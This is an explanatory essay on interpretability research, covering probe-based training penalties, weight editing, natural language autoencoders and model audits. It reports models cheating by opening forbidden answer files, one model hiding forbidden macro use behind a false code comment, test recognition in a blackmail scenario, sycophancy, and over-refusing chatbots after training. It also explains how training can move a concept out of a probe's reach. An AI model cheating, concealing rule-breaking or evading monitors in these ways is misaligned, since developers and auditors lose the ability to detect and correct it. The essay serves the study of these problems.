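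With the ordinary reward, the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. With the probes, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and by the end of training it solved 96% to 98% of puzzles honestly. A penalty along a random direction had no effect, so the improvement depended on what the probes measured. Deleting the attempts that opened the file, without using a probe, worked in only one of three runs.

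The team then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file that contained the solution. None of the models had trained on chess.

| Training on the number puzzles | Peeked at chess answer | Solved chess puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty read from the model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48% to 60% |
| Penalty read from a separate frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

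Some of the gain in honest solutions came from not peeking, since an attempt that opened the file could not count as honest. But the untrained model solved only about 37% of the chess puzzles on which it did not peek, so the penalised models also seem to have become better at the task. It is less clear why the frozen model gave the best result. The paper identifies it as Qwen3.6-35B, which is larger than the model in training, when describing the set-up, but calls it a frozen copy of the base model in the results. If it was the larger model, it may have read the attempts more accurately.

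The experiment has other limits. The temptation in chess had the same form as in the number puzzles, so the transfer may not extend to other kinds of cheating. Honest work could earn as much as cheating, unlike in the invented example above. The researchers did not report broader benchmark results, so the models' general performance is unknown. Booth reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire has tested the technique only on models roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

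### Training a model to disregard a concept

Penalising a concept wherever it appears would sometimes do harm. For example, a model can't refuse dangerous requests unless it recognises danger. Fel's team therefore distinguishes the concepts a model expresses from those it relies on. In the French detector, a penalty on reliance would let the network register guillemets (French quotation marks) but stop its answer from depending on them.

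To measure reliance, the researchers take the direction *v* that represents the concept and calculate how steeply the model's output *s* rises when the activations *z* move along *v*. They multiply this slope by the amount of the concept already present, and add the square to the quantity that training minimises:

penalty = λ [(∇*s* · *v*)(*z* · *v*)]²

If the detector's score rises by 0.5 for each unit of "guillemets" and a text has 2 units, guillemets contribute 1 to the score and the penalty is λ. Training can reduce the penalty to zero by making that slope zero, which leaves the 2 units in the activations for a probe to read, or by removing the concept from the activations.

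The team applied this method to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user against the evidence. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, used preference training, in which a model sees two replies to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. Most of the better replies came from a large Qwen model and most of the worse ones from a small one. Blank and others had earlier found that this stage made OLMo much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. But when Fel and colleagues asked a language model to look for sycophancy in the data, it flagged less than 1% of the examples, more of them among the worse replies than the better ones.

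Feature-guided data selection uses a model's activations to find the training examples that teach a trait. In one difficult case, removing 30,000 pairs that activated the sycophancy direction reduced sycophancy only slightly. Filtering acted much like a lower learning rate, since the model became less sycophantic only to the extent that it learned less of everything. The model had apparently learned the trait from a consistent difference between its two teachers, not from particular examples.

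The penalty on reliance kept sycophancy near its level from before preference training. The average score on six benchmarks stayed close to that of the ordinarily trained model, so the model kept the gains from preference training. The result held for OLMo models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. However, other ways of calculating reliance, which had worked on image models, failed on these models. When the team copied five consecutive layers from the penalised 7-billion-parameter model into the ordinary one, the resulting model showed about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy, and its benchmark average changed by no more than 0.6 points.

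Fel and colleagues compared their method with one that Runjin Chen and others at Anthropic introduced in 2025. Chen's team computed "persona vectors", directions for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, and used them to steer models and to flag training data likely to produce a trait. In the method Fel's team tested, a trait's vector is added to the activations during training and removed afterwards. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, training pushes the weights less towards it. Chen's team found that this preserved general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, better than steering the finished model did. In the OLMo experiment, the method gave moderate results, better than filtering but worse than the best penalty on reliance. Fel's team also proved that in a linear model with an adjustable constant, training can cancel the added vector by changing the constant,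 which leaves the model as reliant on the concept as before.

Representation fine-tuning, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to its activations at chosen layers and positions. Its main purpose is to save computation, and no safety problem motivated it. Wu's team trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, a standard efficient fine-tuning method, and their models did better on common-sense questions but worse on arithmetic. A developer could use the method to adapt a model to a customer's task with less computation, or use the same kind of correction to remove an unwanted behavior.

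### Editing the weights of a finished model

A developer can also change weights without training. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had repaired a much smaller model in this way. According to a Russian news report, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), Astra received the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B in a Python workspace and studied the small model's answers to practice problems. It traced a fault to a direction in layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 of about 800 million weights.

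The fault was that Qwen repeated itself. Before the edit, 93% of its answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. Afterwards 33% did, and the share of correct answers rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Performance improved outside mathematics too, with the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rising from 21% to 62.3%. The edit does not seem to have improved Qwen's mathematical ability. Beforehand, about as many answers were correct as stopped before the limit, which suggests that Qwen could already solve many problems but failed to stop. The method produced no significant improvement in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely got stuck in loops.

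Later papers disagree on how far this ability extends. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) set 42 tasks and found that the best AI agents could read small networks and write working game or control policies, but could not yet patch language models. That conflicts with the Qwen result, unless the looping fault was unusually easy to find. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), AI systems edited weaker models to perform tasks specified by sixteen examples. On 7-billion-parameter models, the six completed edits averaged 89.7%, against 73.0% for LoRA, but those figures leave out failed runs, and the largest edits damaged the models. The paper concludes that such editing adds "legibility, not accuracy", because people can inspect a small edit more easily than the result of training.

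The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues went further and let a model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The tests covered only mathematics, so nobody knows whether the edit harmed other skills, and no independent group had replicated the result by late November.

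It is also unclear how much of this is interpretability. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that an AI system may find a useful edit by search, without understanding the network. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) summarises an audit by Ahmed, which found that language models identified small image networks mostly from arithmetic on the outermost layers and from memorised facts about common datasets. Fazl Barez, whose survey of the field is cited above, told Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that Astra had probably acquired the ability from people's earlier experiments. The account of the Qwen repair does include a diagnosis, which identifies a faulty behaviour, two layers and a direction. But Astra could also run the model and check its guesses, so the higher score doesn't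 prove that the diagnosis was correct.

### Why reliability sells

The repair to Qwen shows that reliability and capability differ little in practice. If a model has learned how to solve an equation but never finishes its answer, a customer who asks for the solution gets nothing.

Small gains in reliability matter more when a model works through many steps without supervision. If an agent completes each step correctly 98% of the time and one error ruins the job, it finishes a 20-step job 67% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and real errors are often recoverable, but customers save on checking and repeated work when an agent fails less often. They may also start to give it jobs they previously kept for people.

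Cheating also wastes the developer's training compute. In the number puzzles, 150 updates of ordinary training produced a model that solved nothing honestly, while the same number of updates with a penalty from a probe produced one that could solve the puzzles honestly. The developer would have gained from the penalty even if it had no interest in safety. In this simple setting, the developer could have deleted the answer file instead, but no developer can find and close every loophole in thousands of training environments.

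In a more practical example, Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a collapsed lung from 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with the condition already had a chest drain and no other patient did. The classifier could score perfectly in training by detecting the drain, but that would not help it find patients who had not yet been treated. Its accuracy was only 33.3% on the group of test patients it handled worst, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced images, in which drains appeared equally often with and without the disease.

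The team then had Claude Opus 5.5 look at features from a sparse autoencoder and rate which ones marked something other than the disease. Several versions of the method matched or exceeded the balanced result by penalising reliance on those features, without any labels for drains. Each of the four groups in the test contained only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points, and small differences between methods mean little. Naomi Saphra of Boston University told Booth that Goodfire's technique "could be a breakthrough", but that its use would partly depend on whether the improvements justify the human effort of finding and interpreting internal patterns. Having an AI system do some of that work, as the team did here, could reduce that effort.

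SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) quotes a Goodfire investor who looked forward to models that are "safer and more useful". The experiments support both improvements for small models. They also suggest why a developer in a race might adopt such training before anyone knows how it affects the probes.

### How training can hide a concept from a probe

Many safety researchers fear that training on internal signals will destroy monitorability, the degree to which a model's internals or written reasoning still reveal what it is doing. In February 2026, Satya Benson likened the company Goodfire's plans to "the most forbidden technique", a phrase safety writers use for training a model against the tools meant to observe it (*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, Benson, 2026).

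A probe's reading is useful evidence as long as nothing has pushed the model to change it. Once the reading affects the reward, training favours any change that lowers the reading. The model may stop cheating, or it may go on cheating with different activations, and the probe will give a low reading in both cases. In the second case, the developer can no longer use the probe to detect the cheating and may also feel more confident than before. An auditor who later uses the same probe would be misled too. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive, because training changes weights in whatever direction raises the reward.

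Goodfire's own experiments with number puzzles show that this can happen. The original probe began with 98% balanced accuracy, where 50% is no better than guessing. After training with an attached score, the probe's accuracy fell to 57%, although the model had stopped peeking. With detached or frozen scores, it fell only to between 87% and 90%. When the researchers fitted a new probe to each trained model, every new probe reached 97% or 98%. The models therefore still represented the forbidden action, but partly in a different place.

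A second experiment used a probe for harmful answers on two chatbots with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful answer above a random safe one. Training with an attached score lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. After 400 updates on one of the models, it fell to 0.30, so the probe usually scored safe answers above harmful ones. New linear probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.87. In the sycophancy experiment, the original direction's score fell less, from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new probe detected the concept perfectly.

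Fel's team used an image model that had learned to rely on the background to classify birds, and found three places where a concept can go.

| What happens to the concept | Original probe | New linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| It moves to a new direction | Weakens or fails | Works | Works |
| It becomes a product with another feature | Fails | Fails | Works |
| It leaves the layer | Fails | Fails | Fails |

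Movement to a new direction starts quickly. In a two-layer linear model, suppose a concept contributes to the output with coefficient β, and the researchers then block the direction that carries it. The next training step, of size η, restores

Δβ = η‖*w*′‖²β

where *w*′ is the part of the output weights that the block left alone. The model needs *w*′ for its legitimate work, so *w*′ is not small, and the concept starts to return however precisely the researchers blocked it. If η‖*w*′‖² is 0.01, 1% of the old reliance comes back in the first step.

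A feature is harder to detect when the network stores it multiplied by another feature. Suppose *x* is +1 when the model cheats and −1 when it does not, and *c* is an unrelated feature that is equally often +1 and −1. The network could store the product *xc*, which is +1 half the time and −1 half the time whether or not the model cheats, so a linear probe cannot use it to detect cheating. A later layer can multiply by *c* again and recover *x*, because *c*² is always 1. The bird classifier contained something similar. After the researchers equalised the average activations for land and water backgrounds at one layer, linear probes fell close to chance, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and two layers later linear probes could detect the background again.

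Recalibrating the probe often can encourage such codes, even though it seems the natural remedy. In a small artificial network, the researchers repeatedly located an unwanted concept and blocked it. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, a linear probe could read the concept again between blocks. When they did it every 10 steps or more often, the linear probe found almost nothing, but the network still used the concept and reached 80.0% accuracy, close to the maximum possible 80.6%. A nonlinear probe could read the concept almost perfectly. This was a single run on a toy problem. In the chatbots, nonlinear probes raised the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04, so the concept had mostly stayed linear there. Still, the toy result is consistent with *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, which defends this line of research but expresses more concern about methods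 that regularly retrain their probes.

Goodfire replies that circumvention is predictable and leaves traces. Fel told Booth that a pattern that has changed isn't necessarily lost, and the paper pairs each kind of movement it could detect with a suitable probe. The company also argues that ordinary training already threatens monitorability, for example when developers adjust rewards in response to cheating they notice. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* adds that training tends to take the easiest path. If a model can succeed only by defeating a penalty, the penalty has to be extremely robust. If there is an acceptable alternative, the penalty only has to be harder to defeat than the alternative is to learn. The number puzzles fit this argument well, because the honest rule was simple and earned full marks. They provide little evidence about tasks where honest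 work often fails, which developers of frontier models care a great deal about.

Freezing the reader does not remove the pressure either, because the model can still change its text. With a frozen reader, the two chatbots' scores for harmful answers fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, and they kept at least 98% of their general usefulness. But the share of safe requests they answered fell from 98% to 80% for one and 86% for the other. With longer training, they produced moralising monologues and strings of refusals, and answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests, while the original probe still worked. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives another example of evasion through text. In early experiments, simple probes that averaged over a reply or read only its last token stopped catching cheating as replies grew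 longer during training. A probe that learned which parts of a reply to weigh was more robust.

It is encouraging that new probes recovered the concept, but in the puzzle experiment the researchers tested these probes on attempts that the untrained model had written. The test shows that a trained model still distinguishes forbidden actions when it reads them, but not that a probe would catch the trained model's own cheating, which had become too rare to test. Small models and short runs also can't settle what will happen in frontier models. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would help probes, but a larger model also has more capacity for complicated codes.

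Fitting a new probe also requires labelled examples of the behaviour. These were easy to collect when the behaviour was opening a file, because the model either opened it or did not. If a model no longer deceives openly, a developer may have no examples of deception to fit a new probe, and no other way to tell that the old one has failed.

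## What the same tools have delivered for safety

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic gave a chatbot a secret objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Because Marks and his colleagues knew the objective, they could check which auditing methods worked, which is rarely possible with an ordinary model.

### A model with a planted objective

The secret objective was to please reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers planted it in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fake University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 mistaken preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless,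 such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. An auditor who noticed its liking for chocolate still had to find the motive behind all the odd behaviours.

The three teams that found it could inspect the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but also behavioural tests and plain searches of the data, so their success is at least as much evidence for the value of access as for the value of interpretability.

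Later work by Trenton Bricken and others makes interpretability's contribution look smaller. They replaced the human teams with AI agents, which could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without them. Fraser-Taliente's team worries that the autoencoder was mainly a complicated way of searching for incriminating text. A developer can search its own training data without an autoencoder. Such a search also finds nothing if the model's motive did not come from particular documents.

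Nobody intended to release this model, so the game did not change any product decision. A team with no interest in safety would also want to know why its chatbot puts chocolate in every recipe, but it might be satisfied with correcting the recipes and would have less reason to look for an objective behind this and other behaviors.

### From activations to text and back

In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a tool meant to find such motives without access to the training data. It turns a model's activations into a written description, then rebuilds the activations from that description alone. A sparse autoencoder works on the same principle, but uses a long list of features instead of ordinary sentences.

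Researchers start with three copies of the model they want to study. The first copy stays frozen and supplies activations from one layer. The second, the verbaliser, receives the activations for a single token and writes a description of a few hundred tokens. The third, the reconstructor, reads the description and outputs its own list of numbers. If the original activations are *h* and the rebuilt ones are *ĥ*, training tries to minimise

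‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since its output is a list of numbers that can be compared with the correct list. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors.

The researchers compare the autoencoder's error with the error from always guessing the average activations. If guessing gave a mean error of 0.50 and the autoencoder gave 0.15, the autoencoder would have explained 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 70%, of the variation. The autoencoders in the study explained 60% to 80%.

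This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so a private code between verbaliser and reconstructor would work just as well. To discourage such a code, the researchers first train both on another Claude model's summaries of text, and later penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. In early experiments without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. They also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to have been in the meaning of the words.

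### Tests that Claude recognised

Developers test models in invented situations that tempt them to misbehave. A model that recognises such a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic used interpretability to study this problem before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

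Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders to investigate whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But the autoencoder's description of the model's activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

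To measure how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description for each token. They counted a response as showing test recognition if a grading model found it in any of the 50 descriptions. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed recognition in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. It said so in more than 5% of responses only in the blackmail evaluation.

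Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, puts recognition at 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. In ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, it was below 1%.

The 5% threshold is not far above the method's possible error rate. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude for coding, the method flagged two, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Small mistakes also add up, because the method flags a response if any one of 50 descriptions mentions test recognition. If it wrongly found test recognition in one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of responses that contained none. Such errors would not easily explain the 26% figure, but they could explain a result only slightly above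 5%.

Two experiments give better evidence that the measurement responds to the model's recognition that it is being tested. The researchers steered Opus towards and away from its representation of being tested in six evaluations, and measured recognition rose and fell accordingly in all six. They also had Claude make test prompts more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Across eleven evaluations, measured recognition fell or stayed the same with the more realistic prompts, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

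The method can also miss a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the blackmail evaluation it found less recognition than the model openly expressed, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. For these reasons the researchers recommend using the numbers to compare evaluations, not as the probability that the model thinks it is in a test.

The measurements affect how much weight a developer should put on good behaviour in tests, and Anthropic plans to repeat them in future audits. Neither of its two accounts reports that the measurements delayed or prevented a release. Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic used a simple probe for the same purpose on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found recognition in 8% to 17% of cases. Anthropic did limit access to that model, but The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* attributes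 the decision to cybersecurity concerns.

A team that only wanted a better product would have some use for this work, because it also needs tests that predict how a model performs for customers. It would care less about whether the model is hiding its suspicions.

### Faults that the audits explained

The clearest practical result came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Autoencoder descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of the other language long before it started writing in that language. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

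The researchers guessed that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which a developer would want to repair. Because the fault also made the product worse, any company selling a chatbot to English speakers would have wanted the same diagnosis, whatever it thought about safety.

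Another case looked more like deception. A user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Because the descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer, and not earlier, the researchers concluded that Opus had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive. A second technique, which uses sparse-autoencoder features to trace what causes an output, supported this. It showed that Opus had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it called the tool, and attended to that answer more strongly than to the tool's result.

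In a more worrying case, Mythos Preview's instructions during training prohibited macros, which are small programs that automate a task. The model used one anyway and put a line in its code stating that it had not. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but the descriptions called the line a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". A developer could use such a finding to correct the reward, or even penalize the model for such readings, as Goodfire did with probes. A business would value the correction too, because customers do not want programs that make false claims about themselves.

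In all three cases, the tool helped researchers explain a behaviour that someone had already noticed or could find by reading the transcript. That saves time and may prevent a wrong conclusion, as it did with the arithmetic, but it is a smaller achievement than finding a danger that every other method would have missed.

### How far to trust the descriptions

Natural language autoencoders often produce descriptions that contain made-up claims. For a line of verse about a carrot, one description referred to a white jacket that was not in the text. According to The Decoder, claims about general topics are right about 64% of the time and claims about specific details only 24%. A description of a text about Korean history, for example, might get the subject right but name a source that the text did not mention. Claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens are more reliable, so Anthropic's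 researchers look for repeated themes and then check them by other methods.

These accuracy figures cover only claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check against the text itself. There is no similar way to check a claim about what the model suspected or intended. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it may infer a plausible motive that the activations do not contain.

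Researchers can test a description by changing it and seeing how the model's behavior changes. Given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", Opus tended to end the second line with "rabbit", and the descriptions showed this rhyme in advance. The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words in a description with "mouse" and words related to it, then used the reconstructor to turn the difference between the two descriptions into a steering direction. This worked only about half the time, with Opus ending the line in "mouse" or "house" instead.

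In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward. Opus usually gave an even number and did not mention the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, Opus gave odd numbers more often. This suggests the descriptions had captured something that influenced the choice. However, the original behaviour changed with small edits to the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

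The model with the planted objective offers a stricter test because its motive is known. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Anthropic reports that agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This improves on the earlier sparse autoencoders, though the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

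The experiment's details also limit what a developer can conclude from it. The autoencoder had to read a layer near the middle of the model to reveal the motive, and versions that read a later layer revealed only individual preferences. In a real audit, nobody would know which layer to choose. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. When the agents could search only the early training data, where the invented documents were, they often found those documents almost immediately and gained nothing from the autoencoder.

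The computing power required is another obstacle. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the reinforcement stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Because each description runs to hundreds of tokens, the researchers consider it impractical to apply the method to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, or to monitor a model continuously during training. An auditor therefore has to choose which tokens to examine, and may choose the wrong ones.

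### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, published disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Simple probes on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests missing from the training examples. Classifiers that used a few sparse-autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

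One reason may be that the autoencoder's copy of the activations leaves out some of the information about harmful intent, which only a probe on the original activations can use. Sparse autoencoders can also produce plausible features from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so plausible features are weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network uses.

Fraser-Taliente's team found a similar weakness in auditing. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents find the planted objective, whether or not the agents could search the training data. The features identified chocolate in recipes but not the idea of exploiting a reward model.

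Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after its negative results. Later in 2025, it announced a more pragmatic approach. Researchers would choose a concrete problem relevant to safety, try simple methods first and measure their progress, and would no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. The results changed the lab's research plans, which is different from changing how a model is trained or released.

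They would also interest a commercial team. A company that has to block harmful requests saves money by using a probe, because the model computes the activations anyway. But the comparison tested only how well a concept could be detected once the researchers had named it. Sparse autoencoders may still help people discover concepts they did not think to look for, as happened when Goodfire used them on chest X-rays.

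### Whether most neurons have one job

Many researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because they thought single neurons were too confusing to study directly. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was largely a mistake. He had helped establish the older view, and he calls the new one a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

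He argues that neurons often start with one meaning and develop others from it. A language neuron that at first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. If superposition were the cause, the meanings could be unrelated, and a researcher who knew one could infer almost nothing about the others.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. He had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of the original, but he judged 99% to 100% of those in the improved versions easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced these improvements to help deep layers learn better, so in this case work on capabilities made a network easier to understand.

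Cammarata's figures for language models depend more on judgement. A neuron in a modern language model can have a positive or a negative activation, and he calls each sign a pole. He estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times reports a separate check on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model that Cammarata studied in 2023.

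| Year | Model | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 neurons | Neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

The rise from 1.7% to 90% compares different models and different measures, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in his newsletter. The comparison within GPT-2 XL is fairer, but the standard for success still changed. Cammarata says the numbers depend on the threshold for "one thing" and on how many weak activations one includes. In sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons with strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures, though he notes these samples were small.

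Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too broadly, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. This is a serious objection, because people can usually find something in common among the things they already know activate a neuron. A good description should also predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs.

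*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) tested short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, written by AI agents. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would activate on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text, which is an easier test than distinguishing similar passages. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Loosely chosen labels could not easily produce results this good. The team accepts that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

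The same study found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised blocks increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. An auditor might therefore need to examine only a small fraction of the network for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), tested how this fraction changes with model size in 23 open models. At the same permitted rise in error, the share of neurons that Google's Gemma 3 models needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for each token was about twenty times higher. Larger models may therefore be more work to audit even if their neurons are cleaner.

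In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) partly support Cammarata by looking at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 makes the word "John" more likely in response to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

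All this work studied open models after their developers had released them, so it could not have affected those releases. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that it is unknown whether the same methods work on the leading labs' private models. If they do, a commercial team would benefit directly, because an engineer tracing a coding error could use the same neuron descriptions as an auditor tracing a lie. Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, hopes that interpretability will help people steer models towards "more performant, reliable, and aligned AI".

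The engineer can stop when the error disappears, but an auditor who wants to rule out deception has to know that no other part of the network can produce it. Nanda doubts that neuron descriptions can show that. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which might seem harmless on its own but still form part of a dangerous plan when it activates together with a neuron for socks.

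## Weighing safety gains against capability gains

A tool that helps both an auditor and an engineer may help one much more than the other. Comparing the two benefits requires a common unit, and time is a convenient one.

### A ledger in months

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety researchers need 60 more months to learn how to make a dangerously capable model safe, and that developers will build such a model in 48. The world would then have the model for 12 months before anyone knew how to make it safe. A research result can shorten either the 60 months or the 48.

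| Effect of the result | Safety work left (months) | Time to dangerous capability (months) | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No result | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Saves 5 months of safety work and 2 of capability work | 55 | 46 | 9 |
| Saves 2 months of safety work and 5 of capability work | 58 | 43 | 15 |
| Speeds up both, cutting each wait by 10% | 54 | 43.2 | 10.8 |

Cutting safety and capability work by the same percentage narrows the gap because safety work takes longer, and 10% of 60 months is more than 10% of 48. The gap narrows as long as the percentage cut to capability work is less than 1.25 times the cut to safety work (60 divided by 48). But equal percentage cuts can never close the gap, and they bring the dangerous model closer. In the last row it arrives almost five months earlier, which leaves governments and everyone else less time to prepare.

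### What the ledger leaves out

A model could cause a catastrophe before the single date on which the ledger places the danger, or long after it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) instead models a hazard, the chance of catastrophe or loss of control at each moment. The hazard depends on how capable models are, how fast they are improving and how much researchers have learned about safety. Safety knowledge *S* multiplies the hazard by *e*^(−*S*). In the paper's calibration, a month of safety research at the usual effort adds 0.086 to *S*, so a year adds about 1.03 and reduces the hazard at every later moment to 36% of what it would have been.

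Applying this formula to the ledger leads to a similar conclusion. A result worth five months of safety research adds 0.43 to *S*. If it also brings every level of capability two months closer, researchers have two months less to learn before each level, which subtracts 0.17. The net gain of 0.26 lowers the hazard at each level by about 23%. If the result instead saves two months of safety work and five of capability work, the hazard rises by about 29%. These figures ignore the part of the hazard that depends on the pace of progress.

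Nobody knows how productive safety research is, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats its productivity as an unknown. At the value the paper fits, one month of research removes 8.3% of every later hazard. At half that value, it would remove about 4.2%. The paper also lets this productivity vary with model capability, so the two waits in the ledger may not be independent. In the audits of the model with a planted objective, AI agents did work that human teams had done before. Stronger agents might do that work better, but stronger models might also be harder to understand.

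According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability level, but it also prolongs exposure to the risks of the current level. If safety research produces no learning, slower progress only adds exposure. In the paper's main comparison, moving computing power to safety research reduces hazard by 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from serving customers.

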